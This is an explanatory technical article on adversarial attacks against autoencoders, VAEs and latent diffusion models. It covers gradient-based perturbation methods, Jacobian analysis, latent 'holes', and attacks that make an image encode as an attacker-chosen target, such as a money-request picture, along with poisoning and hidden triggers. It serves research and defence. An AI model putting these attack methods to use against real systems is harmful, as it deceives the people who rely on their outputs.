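# Latent-Space Vulnerabilities in Generative Models

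## What an autoencoder learns and where an attacker can intervene

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress an input and then rebuild it. The encoder maps the input, such as a photograph, to a much shorter list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder maps a latent code back to an output. The latent space is the space of all such codes. Many systems that generate images or speech contain an autoencoder because producing a short code and decoding it takes far less computation than producing every pixel or sound sample directly.

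Latent-space vulnerabilities are weaknesses in this learned map between items and codes. An attacker who exploits one may make a system encode a harmless-looking picture as a different picture, steer or corrupt the decoder's output, or learn something about the training data. Early work on attacking neural networks dealt mostly with classifiers, which assign labels. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) was among the first papers to apply the same methods to autoencoders.

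### One image through the networks

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 196,608 numbers. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained a text-to-image model whose encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and outputs a grid of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers at each. This reduces the photograph to 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer. The decoder turns these back into 196,608 numbers, which form the reconstruction.

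The reconstruction resembles the photograph but doesn't match it exactly. On a standard photograph collection, an autoencoder of this shape reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels, where higher is closer) of about 24. A version that compressed less, shrinking each side by a factor of four, reached about 27.5. Reconstructions therefore contain some error even without an attack, and a claim that an attack damaged one is hard to assess without that baseline.

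The decoder accepts any code of the right shape, whether or not an encoder produced it. Kos and colleagues point out that users of many generative models skip the encoding step and instead sample new codes or edit individual numbers in a code. Generation depends on the decoder accepting such codes, but this also lets an attacker who can reach the codes replace or edit them.

### The objective of a variational autoencoder

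If developers train an autoencoder for reconstruction alone, nothing obliges it to arrange its codes in any useful order, and a point picked at random from the latent space may decode to rubbish. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, deals with this by making the encoder's output a probability distribution. For each image x the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the code. The code z is then a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Training also uses a prior p(z), a fixed distribution over codes that takes no account of any image, usually a standard normal. The quantity to maximise is

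$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over images for a given code.

The first term, the expected log-likelihood of the reconstruction, is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image when codes are drawn from the encoder's distribution. It is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior and is zero only when the two are identical. For normal distributions, each number in the code contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows when the encoder moves the mean away from zero or makes the noise very small. But an encoder that gave every image mean 0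 and standard deviation 1 would transmit nothing about the image, so training has to balance the two terms against each other. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

Writing the draw as μ + σε moves the randomness into a separate input, so derivatives can pass from the reconstruction back through the code to the encoder. Developers use those derivatives to adjust the networks' weights. An attacker with a copy of the model can take derivatives with respect to the input pixels in the same way.

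Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put an adjustable weight β on the KL term:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β restricts how much information the code can carry, so the reconstructions lose fine detail. In exchange, it is meant to produce codes in which each number tracks one property of the scene, such as lighting or rotation.

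The KL weight matters for security because it affects which images become neighbours in latent space. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat the KL term as an upper limit on the information that a code transmits per image. Lowering this limit makes the distributions of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses one image with another. This confusion adds least to the reconstruction error when the overlapping images look alike, so a strong KL term encourages the model to place similar images close together. They tested this on pictures of a single blob at different positions on a black canvas. With β = 150, small steps along the two learned directions moved the blob a little. With β = 1, the ordinary VAE setting, the same was true across much of the latent space, but in some places a small step moved the blob a long way or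 produced two blobs. The images were very simple and β = 150 is a severe setting, but the experiment shows that the ordinary VAE objective does not guarantee a smooth map. How far a particular small step moves the output depends on the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives.

Large image generators, by contrast, give the KL term very little weight. Rombach and colleagues weighted it by only about 10⁻⁶ because they wanted faithful reconstructions. To the reconstruction error they added a perceptual loss, which compares images through the features of another network, and an adversarial loss, which comes from a network trained to tell reconstructions from originals. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the same three-part loss (reconstruction, adversarial and KL terms) for the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion,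 a widely used image generator of this design. The loss terms differ in scale, so 10⁻⁶ is not directly comparable to a β. Even so, such a network is a VAE mostly in form, and results on small VAEs with β at 1 or above may not carry over to it.

### Discrete tokenizers and latent diffusion models

A discrete tokenizer replaces each vector in the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, encoded images of 128 by 128 pixels as grids of 32 by 32 positions, using a codebook of 512 entries. Each position stores only the nine-bit index of its entry, so the image takes up about 43 times fewer bits than the original. Rounding to the nearest entry has no useful derivative, so during training they copied the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. Two further loss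 terms keep the encoder and codebook aligned. A codebook loss moves the entries towards the encoder's outputs, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes the aim as making each entry summarise a cluster of them. A commitment loss keeps the encoder's outputs near the entries they select. The KL term drops out because it is constant under a uniform prior over the codebook. A second model then learns which indices tend to follow which, much as a language model does with words, and generates new grids for the decoder. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) cites the speech system Fish-Speech and the multimodal model Janus-Pro as examples of this design. An attacker's small shift to the encoder's output has no effect unless it crosses the boundary between two entries, in which case the whole entry changes.

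A latent diffusion model generates images in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first. They then encoded training images, added noise of varying strength to the codes, and trained a second network to predict that noise by minimising the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², where ε is the noise, z_t the noisy code, t the noise level and ε_θ the network's prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, and decodes the result once. A text prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which let each position in the latent grid draw on the words. Rombach and colleagues used latent space to save computation, since the most powerful diffusion models working directly on pixels had taken 150 to 1,000 days to train on a single graphics processor of the time. Developers usually freeze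 the autoencoder while training the diffusion model, and they can reuse it for many such models. Rombach and colleagues published theirs. A flaw in one released encoder may therefore recur in every generator built on it. However, the image encoder does not run when a user supplies only text, so an attacker who alters a picture must get it into the training data or into a task that takes a picture as input, such as editing.

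### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. The adversarial perturbation δ is the difference between that input and the original. Researchers quantify this resemblance by capping the size of δ, and call the cap the budget. A common choice is 8/255 per pixel value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight levels, about 3 per cent of the range. The attacker may change all 196,608 values in the example photograph at once. Other budgets limit the total change, for instance its Euclidean length, and so allow larger changes to a few values.

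A perturbation budget only approximates what people notice. Patterned noise of eight levels may be visible against a clear sky, whereas shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel usually exceeds the budget even though nobody would see it.

The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established. It repeats one update:

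$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big)$$

Here J is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, α is the step size and ε is now the budget. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise J. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the projection keeps the input valid, which for an image means legal colour values. After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker keeps the perturbation that raised J the most.

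Lee and colleagues ran ten such rounds against the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a step of 0.02. With these settings, a value reaches the limit after two moves in the same direction, and later rounds mostly revise which values go up and which go down. For J, they used the difference between the original image and the decoder's reconstruction of the altered one, so this was an output attack. A latent attack uses the distance between codes instead. An attacker who has a particular target image reverses the sign and reduces the distance to that target.

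The method's reputation comes from work on classifiers. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), its repeated small steps and random starting points make it much more effective at finding adversarial examples than a single large step, and it has become the standard benchmark for defences. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the strongest attack to date for someone who knows the whole model, but adds that this is partly because few people still look for stronger ones. It is still a local search, so although a successful run proves that a weakness exists, a failed run proves only that the search did not find one with this J and these steps.

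### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. White-box access, as Wiyatno and colleagues use the term, means the attacker has the model's full architecture and parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only observe outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as having the public autoencoder but not the private diffusion model used with it. An attacker without the weights can sometimes craft a perturbation on a similar model and rely on transferability, the tendency of examples made for one model to work on others.

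Knowledge of a model is separate from control over it. In the scenario of Kos and colleagues, a sender compresses images with a VAE and transmits the codes to a receiver. The attacker has a copy of the VAE, and so knows the model fully, but cannot alter the codes and controls only a picture that the sender might choose to compress. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker changes what the model learns and needs no access to the finished system. Nightshade, one of the attacks that Lee and colleagues test against, uses altered training images to teach a generator to answer a prompt for one concept with pictures of another.

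| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A way to supply or alter an image that the system will encode; the encoder's weights, or a similar model from which the perturbation transfers | A code or reconstruction that belongs to a different image; a failed or degraded edit |
| Latent code | Write access to codes in storage, in transit or inside a running pipeline; the decoder's weights help in choosing the change | Chosen or corrupted outputs, with no need for an input that looks natural |
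| Training process | A way to add or alter training data, or to change the training procedure or the weights before release | A hidden trigger, or a lasting wrong association between a prompt and its images |
| Queries to the finished model | Black-box access at the least; codes or weights make the attack stronger | Evidence that a given item was in the training set; information about private inputs; feedback for refining an altered input |

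## Why a small change can move a latent code or an output a long way

A budget caps the size of a perturbation in pixel values, but the encoder and decoder each stretch some changes and shrink others. An attacker with a small budget therefore looks for a change that the network stretches strongly. Many papers also attribute the effect to regions of latent space outside the codes used in training, where nothing in training fixes what the decoder produces. Trained autoencoders have both properties, but the evidence that attacks depend on them is uneven.

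### Jacobians, singular values and the pullback metric

The Jacobian J of a network f at an input x is the matrix of its first derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output i changes with input j. For a small change δ,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta$$

The encoder in the earlier example turns 196,608 colour values into 4,096 code numbers, so its Jacobian J_E has 4,096 rows and 196,608 columns. The decoder's Jacobian J_D has 196,608 rows and 4,096 columns. Both Jacobians vary from point to point, so an encoder may respond weakly to small changes in one photograph and strongly to small changes in another.

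At any point, J maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the factors by which it stretches them. If s₁ = 10, a step of 0.01 in the matching direction moves the output by 0.1. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. It equals 1 when the network stretches every direction it transmits by the same factor. A matrix with a very large condition number is called ill-conditioned. *GRILL* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) sets the condition number to infinity when a matrix loses an input direction. By that convention, every encoder that compresses is ill-conditioned. Around the example photograph, at least 192,512 directions have no first-order effect on the code.

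The pullback metric is G = JᵀJ. It measures the length of a small input change by its effect on the output:

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top G\,\delta}=\|J\delta\|$$

*Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) explains that, under this measure, a direction that J sends to zero has length zero, and the directions with the largest singular values are the longest. The eigenvalues of G are the squares of J's singular values. The encoder's metric G_E measures how much a change in an image changes the code, and the decoder's metric G_D measures how much a change in a code changes the image. According to *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025), the decoder's largest singular values appear to correspond to fine, spatially detailed pixel changes.

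How unevenly a decoder stretches its latent space depends on training as well as architecture. *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (2025) compared condition numbers across the latent spaces of several decoders and found better values when training included certain penalties on local distortion.

### The most damaging direction

Suppose an attacker wants to move the code of x as far as possible with a perturbation of Euclidean length ε. To first order, the squared shift in the code is

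$$\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|^2\approx\|J_E\,\delta\|^2=\delta^\top G_E\,\delta$$

where E is the encoder. Write δ as a sum of the perpendicular unit eigenvectors of G_E, with coefficients cᵢ. The squared shift becomes Σλᵢcᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues, and the budget requires Σcᵢ² = ε². Every unit of budget spent on a lesser eigenvector would yield more on the top one. The best perturbation therefore lies entirely along the top eigenvector, in either direction, and moves the code by s₁ε.

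Gradient ascent finds this direction without computing the whole matrix. The gradient of the squared shift is 2G_Eδ, so each step enlarges the component of δ along the top eigenvector by the largest factor. Rescaling δ to the perturbation budget shrinks all its components by the same factor, so after enough steps δ lies mostly along the top eigenvector. The gradient is zero at δ = 0, which is one reason to start from a small random perturbation.

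The result depends on limiting the Euclidean norm of the change. Under the per-pixel limit of 8/255, the linear problem has a solution at a corner of the permitted box, where every colour value changes by the maximum amount, and the top eigenvector generally does not point at a corner.

### A stable reconstruction can hide an unstable code

Take an autoencoder with two input numbers, two code numbers and two output numbers, and these Jacobians:

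$$J_E=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_D=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_DJ_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder is the product J_D J_E. Here the product is the identity, so any input change reaches the output at its original size. Its condition number is 1, although J_D and J_E each have a condition number of 100.

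| Change | Resulting shift in the code | Resulting shift in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 0.1 along the first axis | 1 | 0.1 |
| Input, 0.1 along the second axis | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Code, 0.1 along the first axis | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Code, 0.1 along the second axis | 0.1 | 1 |

A stable reconstruction is no evidence that the code is safe. Testing this autoencoder by altering inputs and inspecting reconstructions would reveal nothing wrong. But an input change of 0.1 along the first axis moves the code by 1, and any system that reads the code, such as a classifier or a search index, receives the full shift. An attacker who can write to the code can move the output by 1 by changing the code by 0.1 along the second axis. An input attack barely reaches this weakness because the encoder shrinks changes along the second axis a hundredfold relative to the first. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues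 describe the same masking of weaknesses in real autoencoders and build an attack around it.

Real networks show a milder version of the gap. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) attacked a VAE trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. When they attacked the encoder, the reconstructions of the original and altered digits had a structural similarity of 0.70, where 1 means identical. When they attacked a simple classifier that reads the code, only 8 per cent of the digits kept their predicted class. The two figures come from different perturbations, so they do not describe the same altered images, but a user who looked only at the similarity would expect the code to be much less fragile.

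### Khan and Storkey's scores

Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, applied this geometry to VAEs. They averaged the metric over the random noise in the code, which leaves

$$\hat G=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. They proved that the optimal small Euclidean perturbation follows the top eigenvector of this matrix, by the same argument as above. Their term for unequal eigenvalues is directional bias.

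After a single step along the top eigenvector, images of digits, clothing and faces looked almost unchanged, but their reconstructions differed plainly from the originals. There was no comparison with a random step of the same length, so the pictures show that this direction works but don't measure its advantage over others.

They also proposed two robustness scores. The first, the spectral radius, is the largest eigenvalue of the metric and should be low in a robust model. The second, which they call von Neumann entropy, is S = −Σλᵢ log λᵢ, and they interpret a high value as a sign of directional bias. To test the scores, they trained β-VAEs on images of digits and clothing, using 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10. Both scores fell as β rose. At larger β, the attacker also needed a longer step along the top five eigenvectors to change the reconstruction error much.

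The fall in spectral radius is good evidence that a heavier KL term reduces the encoder's maximum stretch. The entropy result doesn't support the further claim that the stretch becomes more equal across directions. The printed formula does not scale the eigenvalues to sum to one, so S depends on their size as well as their spread. Two equal eigenvalues of 0.3 give S = 0.72, and two equal eigenvalues of 0.1 give S = 0.46, although neither pair has any directional bias. With that scaling, equal eigenvalues would give the highest entropy, so a fall in entropy would mean more bias. The condition number, or the top eigenvalue's share of the total, would test the claim directly.

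The effect of a latent shift also depends on how closely the codes are spaced. A heavily weighted KL term crowds the codes together, so a shorter shift may still reach another image's code. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) saw this on clothing images in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*. As the KL weight β rose, their attacks moved the code less, but the altered images still decoded to something closer to the attacker's target than to the original. Because a large β blurs reconstructions, Khan and Storkey tried an alternative called mixup, which trains the model on blends of image pairs.

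A supplementary experiment weighted the encoder's metric by the decoder's, using J_EᵀG_D J_E for the mean and the matching term for the standard deviation. This version predicts movement in the output, and it gave higher spectral radii on the models tested. In the two-dimensional example, the weighted metric is the identity matrix, so it would miss the unstable code. The unweighted metric is therefore appropriate for latent attacks, and the weighted one for output attacks.

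### How far the local picture carries

These results describe very small changes, but a budget of 8/255 across 196,608 colour values allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 14. In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) compared the squared distance an encoder's output moved with the squared distance the pullback metric predicts, averaging over 2,048 random directions for each image, at perturbation lengths from 0.01 to 100. In every trained encoder, the two agreed at small lengths. At intermediate lengths the output moved further than predicted, and at large lengths the ratio of actual to predicted movement fell again.

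Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, reduced the local prediction about 2,000-fold and moved the peak of the excess to perturbations 10 to 30 times larger. A score computed from the Jacobian alone can therefore make a defence look better than it is. The encoders were trained for classification or similar recognition tasks, and the perturbations were in random directions, so the size of the effect for an attacked VAE is still unknown.

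For latent diffusion models, the most direct evidence of stretching comes from comparing attacks with random noise. *CAT* (2025) examined protective perturbations, faint changes that an image's owner adds so that generative models edit or imitate it badly. Every protection method tested moved the image's code further from the clean code than random noise with the same size limit did. Some of that gap follows from compression alone. Suppose an encoder with the 48-fold compression of the earlier example stretched all 4,096 of its transmitted directions equally. Most of a random perturbation's length would lie in directions that the encoder discards, so an optimal perturbation of the same length would move the code about seven times as far (the square root of 48). An attack that beats noise therefore confirms that direction matters, but it is weak evidence that the encoder stretches some transmitted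 directions more than others.

*Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) cites measurements in which the code changed by up to ten times as much as the pixels. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) bypassed the encoder and perturbed the codes directly, with a budget nearly ten times the pixel budget, and the denoiser, the network that predicts the noise, still gave reasonable predictions. By contrast, small changes to the image were enough to make the decoded picture messy. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) likewise found that attacks were much less effective when they could not use the encoder's gradients.

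The tests that removed the encoder suggest that the encoder is the cause, because it stretches small changes in an image into large changes in the latent code. An earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023), instead named the denoising process as the most vulnerable component. But its attacks altered images, so the perturbations passed through the encoder before they reached the denoiser, which means its results isolate the cause less well.

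### Regions that training never covered

A VAE's training loss evaluates the decoder only at codes drawn from the encoder's distributions. Averaging those distributions over the N training images gives the aggregate posterior:

$$q(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(z|x_i)$$

To generate new images, the user draws codes from the prior p(z) instead. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the usual mismatch between p(z) and q(z) as holes, which are regions with high density under the prior but very low density under q(z). The decoder almost never receives codes from these regions during training, so training does little to constrain what it returns there.

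The KL term does not reliably close these holes. Averaged over the training set, it splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_{KL}\big(q(z|x_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+I(x;z)$$

where I(x;z) is the information that codes carry about images. Training can lower the total by closing the gap between q(z) and p(z), or by making the codes less informative. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) treats the KL weight as a control on how severe the holes are, with almost none left at very high weights. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) warns that a stronger weight tends instead to make some code numbers match the prior for every image, after which the decoder ignores them. The positions agree at the extreme, where codes that say nothing about the image match the prior perfectly.

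The latent space can have large holes even when the KL divergence between the trained codes and the prior is small. *D2C* (2021) proves this by cutting a normal prior into regions of equal probability and placing codes in only half of them. Nearly half of all draws from the prior then land in regions with no trained codes, yet the KL divergence is only about log 2, or 0.69. In the ordinary VAE that Kuzina and colleagues trained on clothing images in 2021, the whole KL term averaged 15.1, so holes like these would be hard to notice in the loss. How much harm they do depends on their width. If they are thin strips, every point in them lies close to a trained code, and the output goes badly wrong only where the decoder's Jacobian is large.

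Latent diffusion models have a different mismatch, because their codes come from a trained generator rather than from the autoencoder's prior. The decoder learns from the encoder's codes but then receives the generator's, a problem that *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) calls the decoder train-generation mismatch. The generator's codes differ detectably from the encoder's, though they may not stray far from them. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) tested whether generated codes lie off the surface that the encoder's codes occupy. Re-encoding changed generated and encoder codes by almost the same relative amount (0.016 and 0.017), and a detector based on the size of that change performed at chance. A network given the detailed pattern of the change told the two kinds of code apart fairly well, scoring about 0.85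 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether the two explanations compete

Khan and Storkey attribute the vulnerability mainly to the mismatch with the prior. They say this mismatch distorts the latent space, so that a small input change carries the code into an empty region. Their experiment cannot establish this order of causes, because changing β alters the encoder's stretch, the holes, the spacing of the codes and the quality of reconstruction all at once. Several explanations could therefore account for a correlation between β and the spectral radius.

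In a 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues came closer to testing whether an attack moves the code into a hole. They proposed that it moves the code to where the true posterior is low, meaning that the code is improbable given the original image under the model's decoder and prior. On MNIST, they compared this posterior at the original and attacked codes, and found that a correction that raised it at the attacked codes also improved the reconstructions. But a code in the middle of another digit's well-trained cluster also has a low posterior for the original digit. Their measurement therefore shows that the code has become wrong for this image, but not that it has entered a hole.

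Targeted attacks are stronger evidence that holes are not *necessary*. In 2021 Kuzina and colleagues altered face images so that a large VAE with many levels of codes would encode them like other real faces. When they matched the target's codes at the top two levels, the altered inputs had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals. Their reconstructions scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and 0.25 against the original's. Such an attack aims for a code that a real image produces, so the encoder must move the code far enough, but the code doesn't have to land in an untrained region.

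For changes made directly to the code, untrained regions are a more plausible cause. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, list holes and low-density areas among the reasons for bad decodings, and found that output quality fell as the allowed changes to the code grew. A decoder with large singular values would produce the same decline. They also found deterministic autoencoders more robust to such changes than VAEs, which is hard to explain by holes alone, since a VAE's sampling noise spreads its training codes over more of the space.

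Training the decoder on noisy codes affects both causes. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) uses noise to widen coverage: its encoder gives one fixed code per training image, so without noise the decoder sees only isolated points. The cost is some loss of fine detail. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) justifies the same step by the Jacobian. If D is locally linear and the noise n has variance τ² in each code number, then

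$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(z+n)-x\|^2\approx\|D(z)-x\|^2+\tau^2\sum_i s_i^2$$

so the loss gains a penalty on the decoder's squared singular values. An improvement after such training cannot reveal which weakness mattered. To separate them, an experimenter would have to estimate the density of training codes at the points that attacks reach, and compare attacks that end in dense and empty regions after equal amounts of stretching.

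## Altering an input so that it is encoded as something else

Kos and colleagues describe a scenario in which a sender transmits pictures as VAE codes. The attacker posts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page. When the sender passes it on, the code decodes to an image the attacker chose, such as a request to send money to the attacker's account. Neither the sender nor the receiver sees both images, so neither has a reason to suspect the compression. Similarly, if a surveillance system compresses its video with an autoencoder for storage before analysing it, the analysis may run on pictures the attacker chose.

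The perturbation has to be small enough that the sender still sees a kitten, and it has to bring the decoded image close to the target. Kos and colleagues put both requirements into one quantity and minimised it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; C\,\|\delta\|+\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)$$

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation δ, 𝓛 measures how far the attack is from its goal, and the constant C sets their relative weight. Unlike projected gradient descent, this search has no fixed limit on the size of δ. A small C permits a large, visible change if that brings the target closer, while a large C keeps the change faint even if the attack then fails.

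### Three objectives and what each costs

Kos and colleagues tried three versions of 𝓛. In the classifier attack, the attacker freezes the encoder, trains a small classifier on its codes, and searches for an input whose code the classifier assigns to the target class. The search can use any existing attack on classifiers. However, the attacker needs labelled examples to train the classifier, and the attack does not use the decoder.

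The reconstruction attack is an output attack that minimises the difference between the reconstruction of the altered image and that of a target image x_t. The attacker computes the target's reconstruction once, but every step of the search must run the encoder and decoder and pass the gradient back through both.

The latent attack minimises the distance between the altered input's code and a target code, ‖E(x+δ) − E(x_t)‖, so each step needs only the encoder. The target code can be the code of one image or the average code of many images from one class.

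They tested these attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits, SVHN's street numbers and CelebA's celebrity faces. Their main target was a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose training includes an adversarial loss to sharpen reconstructions. The table gives the average Euclidean (L2) size of the perturbation and the time needed to produce 1,000 altered images. Every attack used the same number of steps.

| Attack | Networks that run at each step | MNIST: L2 change | MNIST: seconds | SVHN: L2 change | SVHN: seconds |
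|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Encoder and small classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| Reconstruction | Encoder and decoder | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | Encoder | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

The reconstruction attack took three to four times as long as the latent attack, but still less than a second per image on 2017 hardware. The computation required therefore did not protect these small models.

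### Digits, street numbers and faces

In the classifier attack on MNIST, the classifier labelled 98.05 per cent of ordinary digits correctly but assigned every altered digit to the attacker's target class. Many of the altered digits' codes did not decode to the target digit. When the target was a 4, most reconstructions looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues attribute this to codes far from the training data, which the classifier labels with confidence but the decoder cannot turn into a plausible digit. The attack is therefore enough to mislead software that reads the code, but it does not reliably make the receiver see the picture the attacker chose.

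This also makes success harder to measure, because the attack misleads a classifier that reads the altered image's code. Encoding the reconstruction again and classifying that second code raised the classifier's accuracy on altered images by 60 per cent on average, and made it possible to count how often the decoded digit had changed.

The latent attack did better on MNIST with a smaller perturbation. In a sample of 100 digits altered to target zero, almost all decoded to a zero. Random noise of the same size left the reconstructions essentially unchanged, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. The perturbations weren't faint, though. An L2 change of 2.96 across the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is a typical change of about 0.105 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, that is more than three times the common limit of 8/255.

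The attack worked much better on some pairs of digits than others. It turned a 4 into a 0 far more often than a 0 into an 8, and success in one direction did not predict success in the other. The results above come from decoding the mean code μ instead of a random draw. With random draws, most reconstructions changed little and the attack generally still worked, so the VAE's sampling noise is not much of a defence here.

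On SVHN, with the same target image for both attacks, the latent attack produced about 85 convincing zeros in 100 reconstructions, while the reconstruction attack produced only about 5 that could pass for zeros. The comparison is not quite fair, because the latent attack's average perturbation was 19 per cent larger and the same value of C is not equivalent when one loss compares codes and the other compares pixels. The extra distortion seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, but only a comparison at equal distortion could show how much of it is due to the objective.

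Some of the latent attack's successes would also not have fooled a sender. Of the paper's 12 examples of altered street numbers, 11 decoded to a zero, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros before decoding, and two more could pass for either a zero or the original digit. No value of C was found that made the classifier attack work on this dataset.

On the CelebA faces, the reconstruction attack came visually closer to the target than the latent attack did, with a smaller average perturbation (8.98 against 9.78). The paper's summary that the latent attack consistently gave the best results therefore holds only for the digits and street numbers.

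Neither objective is clearly better. The latent attack gives equal weight to errors in every code number, although some of these errors change the decoded picture greatly and others barely change it. The search may therefore distort the input to match parts of the code that hardly affect the picture. The reconstruction attack compares the pictures directly, but a local search can settle on a grey blur between two digits, because the blur is usually closer to the target, pixel by pixel, than a sharp image of the wrong digit. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) reports that attacks on the output only blurred the reconstruction.

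### Why an untargeted attack needs a budget

Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted latent attack, which moves the image's code away from the original's without aiming for any other. It usually failed to produce a reasonable altered image. The distance from the original's code can grow without limit, whereas in a targeted attack the distance to the target cannot fall below zero, so further distortion eventually outweighs any reduction in distance.

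The linear approximation makes the difference plain. A perturbation of length r along the encoder's most stretched direction moves the code by s₁r, where s₁ is the largest singular value. The quantity to minimise is then

$$C\,r-s_1r=-(s_1-C)\,r$$

If s₁ is larger than C, every increase in r lowers the objective, so the search enlarges the perturbation until the picture is unrecognisable. If s₁ is smaller than C, the objective is lowest with no perturbation. No value of C yields a moderate perturbation. A fixed budget solves this problem because r stops at the largest permitted size and the search can then only improve the direction. Untargeted attacks on autoencoders, including GRILL, now usually use a fixed budget.

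### Attacks without a clear point of success

An attack on a classifier has succeeded when the label changes. A reconstruction can approach a target by degrees, so researchers have to choose how close is close enough, or else report the whole range. Tabacof and colleagues reported the range. Their attack minimised the same kind of sum as that of Kos and colleagues, with pixel values confined to their legal range. For ordinary autoencoders they compared codes by Euclidean distance. For VAEs, they found that the KL divergence between the altered image's distribution and the target's worked better. Taken in that order, each number in the code contributes

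$$\log\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_a}+\frac{\sigma_a^2+(\mu_a-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}-\frac12$$

where the subscript a marks the altered image and t the target. The gap between the means counts relative to the target's noise. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.5 if σ_t is 0.1 but only 0.005 if σ_t is 1. This makes sense as a measure of damage, because training has already taught the decoder to tolerate noise of about that size.

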